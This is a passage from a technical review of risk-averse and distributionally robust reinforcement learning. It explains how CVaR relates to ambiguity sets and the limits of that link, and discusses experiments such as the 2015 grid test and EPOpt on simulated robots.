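These values follow from the paper's constraint, though the paper does not state them. An adversary without memory does best by making one flip certain to land tails and leaving the other two fair. An adversary that sees the last result can copy the ideal rule for the first two flips and leave the third flip fair after any tail. The sequence heads-tails-tails then has a product of only 1/2 × 2 × 1 = 1, so the adversary leaves half of the budget unused on that sequence.

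The gap widens in a longer episode. Over 100 flips at α = 1/2, an adversary without memory can only lower the mean from 50 to 49.5, while one that remembers every flip can lower it to 46.0 with the same budget, because it can respond to how the episode is going. It makes bad flips more likely when the total is heading for the lower half of outcomes, and stops trying to lower the total when it is clearly too high.

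In general, then, Proposition 1 holds with equality only if the factors can depend on the history or if the state contains enough of it. The CVaR is still a lower bound on the mean return under any adversary of the kind that the paper describes, because steps 1 to 3 of the proof apply to any factors within the budget. For example, an agent with a CVaR of 0.75 has a mean return of at least 0.75 under all those changed models, even if the true worst case is 0.875.

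The adversary doesn't need the complete history. On the chain, the number of heads so far is enough, since the adversary chooses the same odds for the third flip after tails-heads as after heads-tails. The result of the last flip and the remaining budget would also be enough, because the budget is 1 after tails-tails and 2 after heads-tails. More generally, if the agent's policy depends only on the current state and the step, an adversary that knows these and the return so far can reach the CVaR.

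Godbout and Durand analyse this second option. They distinguish factors on whole histories, which define the true CVaR, from factors on single transitions, which depend on the current state and a running risk level. Multiplying the transition factors along a history always gives an admissible factor for that history, but an admissible history factor may not be a product of such transition factors when the agent's actions also depend on the running level. For a policy that depends only on the current state, they prove that both kinds of factors give the same minimum.

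### Earlier budgets that counted deviations

Chow and colleagues compare their budget to the one in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012). There, each state has its own set of plausible parameters, as in a rectangular robust MDP, but only a limited number of states may have parameters that differ from their nominal values. Suppose each flip's chance of heads is nominally 0.5 but may lie between 0.3 and 0.7. If all three flips can deviate, the robust value is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9. If only one can, it is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3.

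Mannor and colleagues studied two versions of the adversary. In the first, the adversary chooses the deviating states before the episode starts. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even when each state's set of parameters is just a line segment, but it becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. In the second, the adversary decides during the episode and the agent sees each deviation after it happens, as a helicopter pilot would notice a storm. This version is easy to solve by planning backward from the last step, with one extra state variable for the number of deviations still allowed.

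The adaptive adversary is stronger, but it leads to an easier problem because it needs to know only the current state and how many deviations it has left, whereas an adversary committed in advance has to weigh all the states against each other.

Mannor and colleagues also gave a statistical way to choose the budget. If each step deviates independently with a small known probability, a formula gives a number of deviations that the episode is unlikely to exceed. For 100 steps with a 1 per cent chance of deviating at each step, the formula gives four, and the episode stays within that limit with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

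The multiplicative budget has no such rule. One reviewer found it unintuitive and asked whether it had a realistic interpretation or only made the mathematics easier. Chow and colleagues replied that it resembled the earlier model, but granted that relating it to a statistical model of parameter errors needed further work. A designer can choose α according to how much bad luck is tolerable, but the paper does not explain how to choose it from the amount of data behind the nominal model.

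### The remaining budget as a state variable

Chow and colleagues added a running risk level y to the state. It starts at α and is multiplied by the adversary's factor after each transition, so the remaining budget is always 1/y. On the three-flip chain, y starts at 1/2, and the first flip moves it to 3/4 after tails or 1/4 after heads, so its average under the nominal model is still 1/2. The agent can calculate the worst-case factors and apply the one for the transition that occurred, so it can track y without observing a real adversary.

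For returns, their proposed Bellman equation is

V(s, y) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over δ of Σ P(s, a, s′)·δ(s′)·V(s′, y·δ(s′)) }

The sum runs over the next states s′, each factor δ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/y, and the factors average 1 under the nominal model. V(s, y) is meant to be the best CVaR at level y that the agent can achieve from state s. The equation correctly evaluates policies that depend only on the original state, but Hau, Delage and colleagues later showed that it is incorrect for choosing policies, in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

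The three-flip chain has no actions to choose, so the equation is reliable there. Let q be the adversary's chance of tails on the first flip. The level becomes q after tails and 1 − q after heads, and the adversary compares the results:

| Chance of tails on the first flip | CVaR of the other two flips after tails | CVaR of the other two flips after heads | Mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
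| 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | not reached | 1 |

For example, the middle row gives 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × (1 + 0) = 0.75. If the adversary made the first flip certain to be tails, it would use the whole budget to remove half a point. Leaving that flip fair would save the budget, but the adversary would then have to spread it over episodes that already had a head.

The level y can take any value between 0 and 1, so a computer cannot solve the equation at every level. Chow and colleagues solved it at a limited number of levels and interpolated linearly between them, using y·V(s, y) instead of V. For a fixed policy and finitely many outcomes, y·CVaR_y is the sum of the worst outcomes, each weighted by its probability, up to a total probability of y, so its graph consists of straight segments. For two coin flips, the slope is the number of heads in the outcomes being added, which is 0 up to y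 = 1/4, 1 from there to 3/4, and 2 after that.

They also proved that repeated updates converge to a single solution and bounded the error from interpolation. Finer spacing between levels reduces this error towards zero. However, the equation itself contains an error that finer spacing cannot correct, so the guarantee of a nearly optimal policy does not hold.

When the adversary gives an event zero probability, y drops to 0 and the budget becomes infinite, so from then on the agent plans for the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, showed that this caution is unnecessary. Suppose again that the agent may take 0.4 points instead of the third flip, and that the first two flips were heads. Its total will be at least 2 whatever it does, too high to affect the CVaR at 1/2. With y = 0, the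 agent compares a sure 0.4 with the flip's worst result of 0 and takes the 0.4, although the flip is worth 0.5 on average.

Rigter and colleagues instead let the agent maximise its mean return whenever its choice can no longer affect the CVaR. In four test problems, including one on a road network with travel times from real traffic sensors, this raised the mean return without worsening the CVaR. Their planner starts from the 2015 equation, so it may miss the best CVaR, but the argument for maximising the mean after good luck doesn't depend on that equation.

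The game is also useful without the equation. In *ACReL*, Godbout and colleagues train two neural networks against each other, one as the agent and one as the adversary, which is given the nominal transition probabilities and the remaining budget. Each player can use an ordinary learning algorithm because it optimizes only the mean return. If each player does at most ε worse against its strongest possible opponent than it would if both played optimally, the agent's CVaR is within ε of the best possible. This guarantee requires networks that can represent the best strategies and a simulator whose transition probabilities the adversary can read and change. It doesn't establish how close actual training comes to optimal play.

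### The grid experiment

Chow and colleagues tested whether an agent that maximises CVaR performs well when its model is wrong. A simulated vehicle had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move carried a penalty of 1 and a 5 per cent chance that the vehicle went to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. Hitting an obstacle carried a penalty of 40 and ended the run. The discount factor was 0.95.

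They computed one policy for the mean cost and another for CVaR at α = 0.11, both on the nominal map. The value 0.11 was just one of the 21 levels at which the algorithm solved the equation. They then created 20 altered maps by moving each obstacle, with probability one half, to a random neighbouring cell. They ran each policy unchanged 20 times on each altered map.

| Policy | Failed runs out of 400 | Average cost of successful runs |
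|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | over 120 | 18.137 |
| CVaR at α = 0.11 | 5 | 18.878 |

The risk-neutral policy failed in at least 30 per cent of runs and the CVaR policy in about 1 per cent. In successful runs their costs differed by only 4 per cent, but discounting shrinks the effect of the extra distance. With a discount factor of 0.95, even an endless route would cost only 20, so the gap between 18.137 and 18.878 corresponds to roughly ten extra moves on a trip of about fifty.

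The size of the crash penalty also affects the comparison. The total discounted cost is about 26 with a crash halfway through the trip and about 18 for a successful run. An agent that minimises the mean cost would therefore take the longer route only if it prevented a crash on at least about one trip in ten. Chow and colleagues kept the penalty moderate because a higher one would have taken more computation. A higher penalty would probably also have made the risk-neutral policy more careful and reduced the difference between the policies.

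The 400 runs also provide less evidence than 400 independent trials would. If an obstacle moves onto a policy's usual route, most of the 20 runs on that map are likely to fail together, so the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 400. All 20 maps are variations on one layout. The paper does not report how often each policy failed on the original map, so it is unclear how many crashes the moved obstacles caused. The experiment also did not include a robust policy for comparison, and a reviewer asked for a test in a more complex environment.

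Still, a difference between 5 failures and more than 120 is too large to dismiss, and the layout suggests an explanation. On the nominal map, the vehicle risks slipping one cell sideways into an obstacle. A policy chosen mostly for its worst 11 per cent of outcomes keeps its distance from obstacles, and the same distance protects it when an obstacle moves one cell towards the route. The model error in this test happened to resemble the random slips already included in the nominal model.

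Proposition 1 does not explain the result, because the altered maps lie outside the ambiguity set for every α above 0. When an obstacle moves into a free cell, entering that cell leads to a crash that had zero probability on the nominal map. The adversary can only multiply existing probabilities, so it cannot make that crash possible. The experiment shows that a CVaR policy can tolerate small shifts of known hazards, though the theorem does not guarantee this. The experiment provides no evidence about new obstacles in open ground or about a vehicle that slips more often than its model predicts. The budget does cover the second kind of error.

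## What the equivalence does not cover

An agent that maximises the CVaR of its total return also maximises a lower bound on its mean return under every model within the trajectory budget, but these are often not the models a designer is worried about. Chow and colleagues recommended CVaR on the basis of this bound as "a unifying framework for risk-sensitive and robust decision making". Later work relies on the same argument. For example, *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to justify training with CVaR to protect against modelling errors.

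### Small errors about known events

The bound is most useful when the model includes the right possible events but gets their probabilities slightly wrong. Suppose a robot's model is exact except at five points in each episode, where the true probability of any next state may be up to 1.5 times its modelled probability. The density ratio of a trajectory is then at most 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. This is within the budget of 10 at α = 0.1, so the robot's true mean return is at least the CVaR at 0.1 that it computed on the model.

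CVaR protects against errors of this kind, and the designer doesn't have to know where the five errors are or build an ambiguity set. A rectangular set for errors at unknown points would have to allow a factor of 1.5 at each step, and its worst case would have an error at every step.

### Events the nominal model rules out

Every model in the CVaR set reweights the nominal one, so an outcome with zero probability under the nominal model has zero probability under all of them. Suppose the agent on the three-flip chain believes that the coin has two heads. Its return is certain to be 3 under that model, so its CVaR is 3 at every α, and its ambiguity set contains only the nominal model. If the coin is actually fair, the mean return is 1.5. Whenever the nominal model and the policy are both deterministic, CVaR equals the mean at every level, and lowering α adds no protection. Route C is another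 example, since its return is certain to be 6 under the nominal model but is 0 under the other.

An agent can form such a belief even from a fair amount of data. If it has seen 100 flips, all heads, and uses observed frequencies as probabilities, it gives tails a probability of zero. But a coin that lands tails 3 per cent of the time would produce 100 heads in a row about one time in twenty.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the main ways to build a set of models around a nominal model, some of which admit events that have zero probability under the nominal model. A limit on relative entropy excludes these events, as CVaR does, because relative entropy is infinite for any model that gives them positive probability. So does a limit on the usual chi-square distance, which averages the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1. Total variation,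 the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event, stays finite. The Wasserstein distance also stays finite. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as the least work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. A fifth option is to keep every model under which the observed data are reasonably likely.

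For the agent that has seen 100 heads, these sets give different values to three more flips:

| Models allowed for each flip | Lowest chance of heads | Worst mean |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio to the nominal model under any finite cap | 1 | 3 |
| Relative entropy from the nominal model under any finite limit | 1 | 3 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Wasserstein distance at most 0.1, with heads and tails one unit apart | 0.9 | 2.7 |
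| Observed data have a probability of at least 5 per cent | 0.97 | 2.91 |

Total variation is close to CVaR in every other respect. With a radius of ρ, the adversary takes probability ρ away from the best next states and gives it to the worst one. What it leaves in place is the worst share 1 − ρ of the nominal distribution, so

worst mean = (1 − ρ) · CVaR at level 1 − ρ + ρ · (lowest value of any state)

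For one fair flip and ρ = 0.2, this is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3, the same as for a coin whose chance of heads may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted version of the set, which leaves out events that are impossible under the nominal model. The last term then covers only the remaining states, so this version, unlike the full set, cannot represent an unforeseen disaster.

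In *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) compared relative entropy with the Wasserstein distance by giving a disaster zero nominal probability and raising its loss from 50 to 1,000. The worst mean loss within a fixed relative entropy did not change, while the worst mean loss within a fixed Wasserstein distance rose by 807.5. That is 85 per cent of the 950 increase in the disaster's loss, so the adversary gave the disaster a probability of 85 per cent on average. The test shows that a Wasserstein set can include a disaster to which the nominal model gives zero probability, but a designer would rarely choose a radius as large as the one tested.

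#### What it costs to include new events

An agent also has to learn what to do after events that never occur in its training. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, give an example with a good state, where the agent earns one point per step, and a bad state, where it earns nothing. In training the agent starts in the good state and never leaves it. The total variation set lets the adversary move the agent to the bad state with probability ρ, and one of the two actions there is more likely to lead back. An agent that learns only by acting in the training environment never finds out which action that is. Lu and colleagues proved that the total shortfall of any learning method on such problems grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Making the bad state reachable with a tiny probability hardly helps, because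 the agent may need exponentially many episodes to see it.

The difficulty disappears if the simulator can start in any state, or if the lowest value of any state is zero. The second condition holds, for example, when every disaster ends the episode with nothing more to gain, so the agent has nothing to learn about what follows. The last term of the formula is then zero, and the worst mean is CVaR multiplied by 1 − ρ. Lu and colleagues used this link to show that agents can also learn efficiently when the set caps the density ratio of each transition, provided that the discounting is strong enough. The blind spot therefore has a practical advantage, because an agent that considers only reweighted versions of its training environment can learn everything it needs there.

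Wasserstein sets have further drawbacks. The designer has to choose a distance between states, which determines how much probability the adversary can give each disaster. With a radius of ε, an excluded state at distance d can receive a probability of at most ε/d. Wasserstein sets also require more computation. Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, reduced robust MDPs with these sets to a series of convex one-step problems. But *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) notes that the worst-case transition probabilities usually have no explicit formula and can change whenever the policy does.

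A distance-based set would not have handled the moved obstacles in the 2015 grid experiment either. When an obstacle moves into a free cell, the chance of a crash on entering that cell jumps from 0 to at least 0.95, so the total variation distance is at least 0.95. A set with that radius for every move would let the adversary crash the vehicle almost immediately on any route. A list of possible maps describes this error much better. But one obstacle affects the moves from all the cells around it, so the list is not a rectangular set, and planning against it can be hard.

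### Errors that repeat at every step

The equivalence also covers only small errors per step when the same error occurs at every step of a long episode. At α = 0.1, the density ratio of a whole trajectory may be at most 10, which over 100 steps allows a uniform factor of only 10^(1/100) ≈ 1.023 per step. A factor of 1.05 per step multiplies to about 131, so α would have to be near 0.0076. Fewer than eight episodes in a thousand would then fall in the tail, and an agent learning from samples would need a great many episodes to estimate the tail average.

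In the grid experiment, the vehicle had a 5 per cent chance of slipping on each move and a budget of about 9. Spread evenly over fifty moves, this budget allows the slip rate to rise by a factor of only 1.045, to 5.2 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, about 23 per cent of trips would have seven or more slips, and all of those trips would exceed the budget. This is a serious restriction because a real fault, such as a worn tyre, tends to persist for the whole trip.

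However, staying within the budget is sufficient for the bound and not necessary. A coin with a 1/4 chance of heads gives three tails a probability of 27/64 instead of 1/8. The ratio is 3.375, well outside the set for α = 1/2, yet the coin's mean return is 0.75, exactly the CVaR. The table compares the coins that satisfy the ratio condition with those that satisfy the bound itself:

| Flips | α | CVaR | Lowest chance of heads within the budget | Lowest chance of heads with a mean no worse than the CVaR |
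|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 41.2 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The condition is stricter than necessary because it applies to every trajectory, including 100 tails in a row, which contributes almost nothing to the mean under any of these coins. In general, it can be relaxed a little. The mean depends only on the distribution of returns, so it is enough for the ratio to stay below 1/α for each possible return, even if some trajectories exceed it. But a designer who relies on the wider range in the last column has to calculate it for the specific problem. That requires specifying the error, and much of the appeal of CVaR was that designers didn't have to do so.

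### Doubt that does not depend on the data

The amount of data behind the nominal probabilities has no effect on the CVaR set. Suppose an agent has flipped one coin 100 times and another 10,000 times, and each came up heads exactly half the time. An ordinary 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.1 for the first coin and 0.01 for the second. A robust agent can use these margins as its ambiguity sets, but CVaR at 1/2 treats the coins alike:

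| Flips observed | Plausible chance of heads | Robust value of three more flips | CVaR at 1/2 | CVaR with α fitted to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.47 | 0.75 | 1.41 |

The last column shows the values when the designer sets α from the data. With a margin of 0.1, the ratio for one flip is at most 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so for three flips it is at most 1.2³ = 1.728, and α = 1/1.728 ≈ 0.58 covers every plausible coin. These values are valid lower bounds, but they are lower than the robust ones because the budget also allows models in which the odds depend on earlier flips. If an episode uses both coins, a single α must cover both, and the adversary can use the budget on the coin that the agent knows well. Once α depends on the data, it no longer measures how much the agent dislikes bad luck.

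Sets built around an estimate avoid these problems. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) proves that total variation, Wasserstein, relative-entropy and chi-square sets of a suitable size contain the true model with high probability. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the robust problem becomes the ordinary one as the estimate approaches the truth and the set's radius shrinks to zero.

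Ganguly and Křetínský instead set the Wasserstein radius in proportion to the entropy of the agent's belief about which of several environment types it faces. Entropy measures how evenly the belief spreads probability over the types. In one example, the agent moves through a corridor where it may slip only in a hidden "storm". The gap between its value and that of an agent that knows the type is 8.4 when its belief is even, 4.4 when it is 95 per cent confident of calm weather, and zero when it is certain.

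The bridge example gives less support to the method. Sprinting across earns 100 in a benign environment and loses 1,000 in a hostile one, while crawling is safe but slower. The agent starts to sprint when its belief in the benign type reaches 0.983. This threshold does not depend on how strongly entropy enlarges the set, because the changing radius lowers the values of both actions equally. An agent that maximised its expected return would therefore switch at the same point. The entropy also measures only doubt among the listed types, so an agent that is certain of one type has a radius of zero even if the true environment is not on the list.

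### Policies that choose at random

Proposition 1 needs a deterministic policy, because the CVaR of the total return does not distinguish an unlucky choice by the agent from an unlucky event. The weights in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* also fail to make this distinction, because they apply to whole trajectories under the policy.

The penalty can be large for an agent that explores. If it chooses an action that always earns one point 90 per cent of the time and an action worth nothing the remaining 10 per cent, its mean return is 0.9 but its CVaR at 0.1 is 0. This CVaR is far too low, but it is still a correct lower bound because the reweightings of trajectories include the models that change only the environment.

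A designer can remove this penalty by drawing all the policy's random numbers before the episode. Each draw gives a deterministic policy, and the average of these policies' CVaRs, here 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, is also a valid lower bound. This average is never below the CVaR of the mixture, because the CVaR formula maximises over a threshold w, and choosing a separate threshold for each draw cannot lower the result.

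This correction still does not account for the protection that randomizing can give the agent. In the earlier game with a prize behind one of two doors, picking at random guarantees half a point on average, while always picking the left door may earn nothing. If the nominal model assigns equal probability to the two doors, CVaR at 1/2 is 0 for both policies. The average over draws is also 0 for both, because it evaluates each door under the model that is worst for that door.

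### Protecting the tail as well as the mean

Proposition 1 gives a lower bound on the mean return under a wrong model, but an agent that uses CVaR because it dislikes bad luck presumably also cares about the tail under the true model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows with a two-outcome example that CVaR is sensitive to model errors. Let the return be 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, with p no greater than α. The CVaR is 1 − p/α, so an error of ε in p changes it by ε/α. At α = 0.1, if the model puts p at 0.05 but the true value is 0.08, the mean falls only from 0.95 to 0.92, but the CVaR falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

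To protect the tail, the agent can maximise the worst CVaR over a set of models. If the set contains every model Q whose density ratio to the nominal model P is at most κ on every trajectory, the answer is simple:

lowest CVaR_α of Z over the models Q = CVaR_{α/κ} of Z under P

The proof applies the dual form of CVaR twice.

1. The CVaR under Q is the lowest mean over distributions R with R ≤ Q/α. Since Q ≤ κP, every such R satisfies R ≤ κP/α, which is the condition for CVaR at level α/κ.
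2. Conversely, take any R with R ≤ κP/α. Then κP − αR is never negative, and its total over all trajectories is κ − α.
3. Let Q = αR + (κP − αR)·(1 − α)/(κ − α). Its total is α + (1 − α) = 1. Because κ is at least 1, the fraction is at most 1, so Q lies between αR and κP. It is therefore one of the allowed models, and R ≤ Q/α.
4. The two sets of distributions R are the same, so the two minima are equal. (If κ and α are both 1, there is only one model and nothing to prove.)

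On the three-flip chain with α = 1/2 and κ = 2, the result is the CVaR at 1/4, which is 0.5. The worst Q doubles the probability of each of the four sequences with at most one head. The worst half of outcomes under Q is then split evenly between no heads and one head.

The value 0.5 is also the lowest mean when κ = 4, and the CVaR at 1/4 when the agent trusts its model completely. A designer who wants a given level of protection against both bad luck and model error has to multiply the two factors. A designer who chooses α = 0.1 to protect against bad luck and then cites Proposition 1 as protection against model error is counting the same factor of 10 twice.

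#### Ni and Lai's robust CVaR

Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, try to solve this combined problem for MDPs. They also arrive at CVaR with a lower level, α/K, and propose computing it with the 2015 algorithm. But their K caps the density ratio of each transition, while the formula requires a cap on the density ratio of the whole trajectory. On the three-flip chain, let K = 1.5, so that the adversary can lower the chance of heads to 1/4 on every flip. Three tails then have a probability of 27/64, and the CVaR at level 1/2 is 5/32 ≈ 0.156. Ni and Lai's formula gives the CVaR at level 1/3 under the original probabilities, which is 0.625, four times the correct value.

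Replacing K with K³ = 3.375, the largest ratio for the whole trajectory, gives the correct 0.156 here. For T steps, the level α/K^T always gives a valid lower bound, but in long episodes this level is so small that the agent plans almost entirely for the worst outcome.

Ni and Lai also consider a limit on relative entropy. They replace the worst CVaR with the entropic value at risk, which is the lowest mean over all models within a given relative entropy of the nominal one. Their derivation has a gap even for a single step. It assumes that raising probabilities by a factor of up to 1/α can raise the average log density ratio by at most the same factor. This would hold if the log ratio were never negative, but it is negative for every event that the changed model makes less likely. A single fair coin flip is a counterexample. With a relative entropy of up to 0.131, the adversary can raise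 the chance of tails to 3/4. The CVaR at 3/4 is then 0, but the formula gives about 0.06, so the formula slightly overstates the protection.

The more promising part of the paper lets the cap vary with the state and action, so the agent can allow for more error in poorly measured transitions than in well-measured ones. Ni and Lai call this risk measure NCVaR. For a single flip at α = 0.8, ordinary CVaR is 0.375. If the true chance of tails may be up to 1.02 times the estimate for the well-measured coin and 1.2 times for the other, the values become 0.3625 and 0.25, and the agent prefers the well-measured coin. The agent is therefore no longer indifferent to data in a one-step choice. For longer problems, their Bellman equation becomes the 2015 equation when all the caps equal 1, so it has the same error when an agent uses it to choose a policy.

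Ni and Lai tested their methods on the same kind of grid as the 2015 experiment. With α = 0.48 and a cap of 2, they planned at level 0.24, and the route became longer. Their comparison of planned routes and value functions shows that the agent became more cautious. They did not run the policies under altered transition probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether the agent would crash less often if its model were wrong.

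## 2016 to 2026: risk-averse policies tested in changed environments

When the true environment lies outside the set of reweighted models, only experiments can show whether training to avoid bad returns still helps. Researchers have used two designs for these experiments. In the first, the agent trains in one fixed simulator, so its bad returns come from chance alone. In the second, it trains across many simulators with different physics, so a return can also be bad because the physics was unfavourable. The 2015 grid experiment used the first design, with a single nominal map.

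### Training in one simulator

*Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* applied the first design to three simulated walking robots. One neural network learned the distribution of returns, represented by 51 samples, and a second learned to choose actions that raised the average of the worst samples. The test added zero-mean random noise of several strengths to the motor forces.

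The risk-averse walkers did better than the risk-neutral ones at every noise level, including zero. The best setting varied by robot, from focusing on the worst nine tenths of returns for one to the worst half for another. An agent that maximises mean return should be hard to beat on that measure in its own noise-free training environment, so part of the risk-averse walkers' advantage probably came from better learning rather than protection against disturbances.

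It is also unclear what risk these agents were avoiding. Two of the three simulators are deterministic once the robot's starting position is set, and so are the policies, so the CVaR of the return equals its mean. The learned samples still differ, probably because of estimation errors. The test was fairly mild too, since zero-mean noise tends to cancel over many steps, unlike a lasting error such as extra weight.

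*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* trained an agent under fixed physics and tested it with changed mass, friction, gravity or motor strength. The agent learned from the output of a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into plausible data, in this case short stretches of robot motion. The method steers the diffusion model towards motion with low returns, but limits the steering so that the density ratio stays at or below 1/α. In most tests, the agent matched or beat its competitors, including one trained on randomised physics and one trained with a constraint on CVaR. It did worse under some extreme changes, and on one robot it lost to a competitor that had twice as much training data.

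The most informative comparison is with PolyGRAD, the same system without the steering. On a hopping robot, PolyGRAD had a slightly higher return under the training physics (3,347 against 3,280), but its return fell more when the physics changed, which is consistent with steering making the agent more robust. On a two-legged walker, the steered agent had a much higher return even under the training physics (4,358 against 3,489), so its lead under changed physics may partly reflect better learning.

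The method also differs from maximising the CVaR of the total return. Each generated stretch of motion lasts only ten steps, so the adversary gets a new budget every ten steps instead of one budget for a run of up to 1,000. A learned model can also produce motion that is impossible in the simulator. The paper nevertheless suggests that the generated motion stays plausible under the training physics, and that this is why extreme changes hurt the agent.

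### EPOpt: the worst trajectories from many simulators

The best-known example of the second design is a method by Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*. It starts from a probability distribution over physical parameters, such as a robot's mass, which represents the designer's beliefs about the real robot. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of parameters and build a simulator from each.
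2. Run the current policy once in every simulator, for up to 1,000 time steps.
3. Rank the 240 trajectories by return and keep the worst share ε. At ε = 0.1, this leaves 24.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the return on the trajectories that remain.

The share ε plays the same role as α in CVaR. At ε = 1 the method keeps every trajectory and maximises the average return across simulators, an approach roboticists call domain randomisation. Starting with a small ε made learning unstable because the agent had too few good trajectories to learn from, so Rajeswaran and colleagues began with ε = 1 and lowered it later.

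They tested the method on a one-legged hopper and on the "half-cheetah", a two-legged runner, both in simulation. Four parameters varied:

| Parameter | Hopper, mean (range) | Half-cheetah, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 6 (3 to 9) | 6 (3 to 9) |
| Ground friction | 2 (1.5 to 2.5) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.7) |
| Joint damping | 2.5 (1 to 4) | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) |
| Joint inertia | 1 (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.125 (0.05 to 0.2) |

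Hoppers that had trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass was even slightly different. The next table shows the returns of other hopper policies over a grid of parameter values. A return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper kept moving forward for the whole run without falling.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with the mean parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
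| Many simulators, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Many simulators, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Many simulators, ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Many simulators, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Many simulators, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Variety in the simulators accounts for all of the gain in the mean, which nearly doubled between the first row and the second. Keeping only the worst tenth of trajectories then lowered the mean by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. This is good evidence that selecting bad trajectories helps beyond randomisation alone, at least for parameters within the training range. Some failures remained, since the 5th percentile is still well below 2,500. At ε = 0.05 both the mean and the 10th percentile fell, possibly because each update used only 12 trajectories. The results for intermediate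 values of ε are irregular, so small differences in the table mean little.

#### A parameter left out of training

Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested a model error absent from the training distribution. They fixed the torso mass at 6 in every training simulator, varied the other three parameters, and then changed the mass in testing. With ε = 0.1, the hopper still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had varied in training. Because the comparison policy had trained in a single simulator, the test does not show whether the tolerance came from varying the simulators or from selecting bad trajectories.

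#### Revising the distribution from data

The last part of the method uses data from the target robot to revise the distribution over parameters. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a parameter setting p is proportional to

(old probability of p) × (product over all observed steps of P_p(s, a, s′))

where P_p(s, a, s′) is the probability that a simulator with parameters p gives to the observed transition. The same rule works for coins. If an agent thinks that a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 and then sees three heads in a row, its probability for the 0.7 coin rises to 93 per cent.

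The target hopper's mass and friction were far from the values the initial distribution favoured. After each run on the target, the method revised the distribution and retrained the policy. Five runs were enough for a return above 2,500, and after about ten the distribution closely matched the target. Learning on the target alone would have taken more than 20,000 runs. However, the target was another simulator, which differed from the training simulators only in the two parameters the method could adjust. Later methods developed the step of revising the distribution for real robots. For example, the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes SimOpt, a 2019 method that adjusts the distribution until simulated trajectories match real ones.

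### Bad luck and bad physics in one ranking

Rajeswaran and colleagues state their objective as the average return over the worst fraction ε of *models*, ranked by mean return. Their algorithm instead ranks *trajectories*, one per model. A trajectory can rank low because the physics was unfavourable or because the agent was unlucky under favourable physics, and the ranking does not distinguish the two.

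The three-flip chain shows the difference. Suppose the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 for the whole episode, and ε = 1/2. The worse half of the models is the 0.3 coin, which has a mean return of 0.9. The worse half of the trajectories are those with at most one head, and their mean return is 0.63. About 22 per cent of these trajectories come from the 0.7 coin.

| What the agent ranks | Chance of heads is 0.3 or 0.7 | Coin known to be fair |
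|---|---|---|
| Models, by mean return | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Trajectories, by return | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The right-hand column matters for the revision step because, once data have narrowed the distribution to a single model, only the agent that ranks trajectories is still averse to chance. To protect only against wrong physics, a designer would have to run the policy several times in each simulator and rank the simulators by average return, which takes many more simulations.

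In the hopper tests the difference was probably small. For a given set of physical parameters, the 10th percentile of the returns at ε = 0.1 was close to their mean, so a low return usually came from unfavourable parameters. During training, however, the policy also varies its actions at random to explore, and the ranking penalises this randomness just as CVaR does.

In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) apply a coherent risk measure directly to a probability distribution over transition models. They prove that this is equivalent to a robust problem with safety constraints. Their method needs no explicit adversary and collects data from only one training environment. In simulated control tasks, it performed well and stayed safe across a range of altered environments.

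### Disturbances outside the training range

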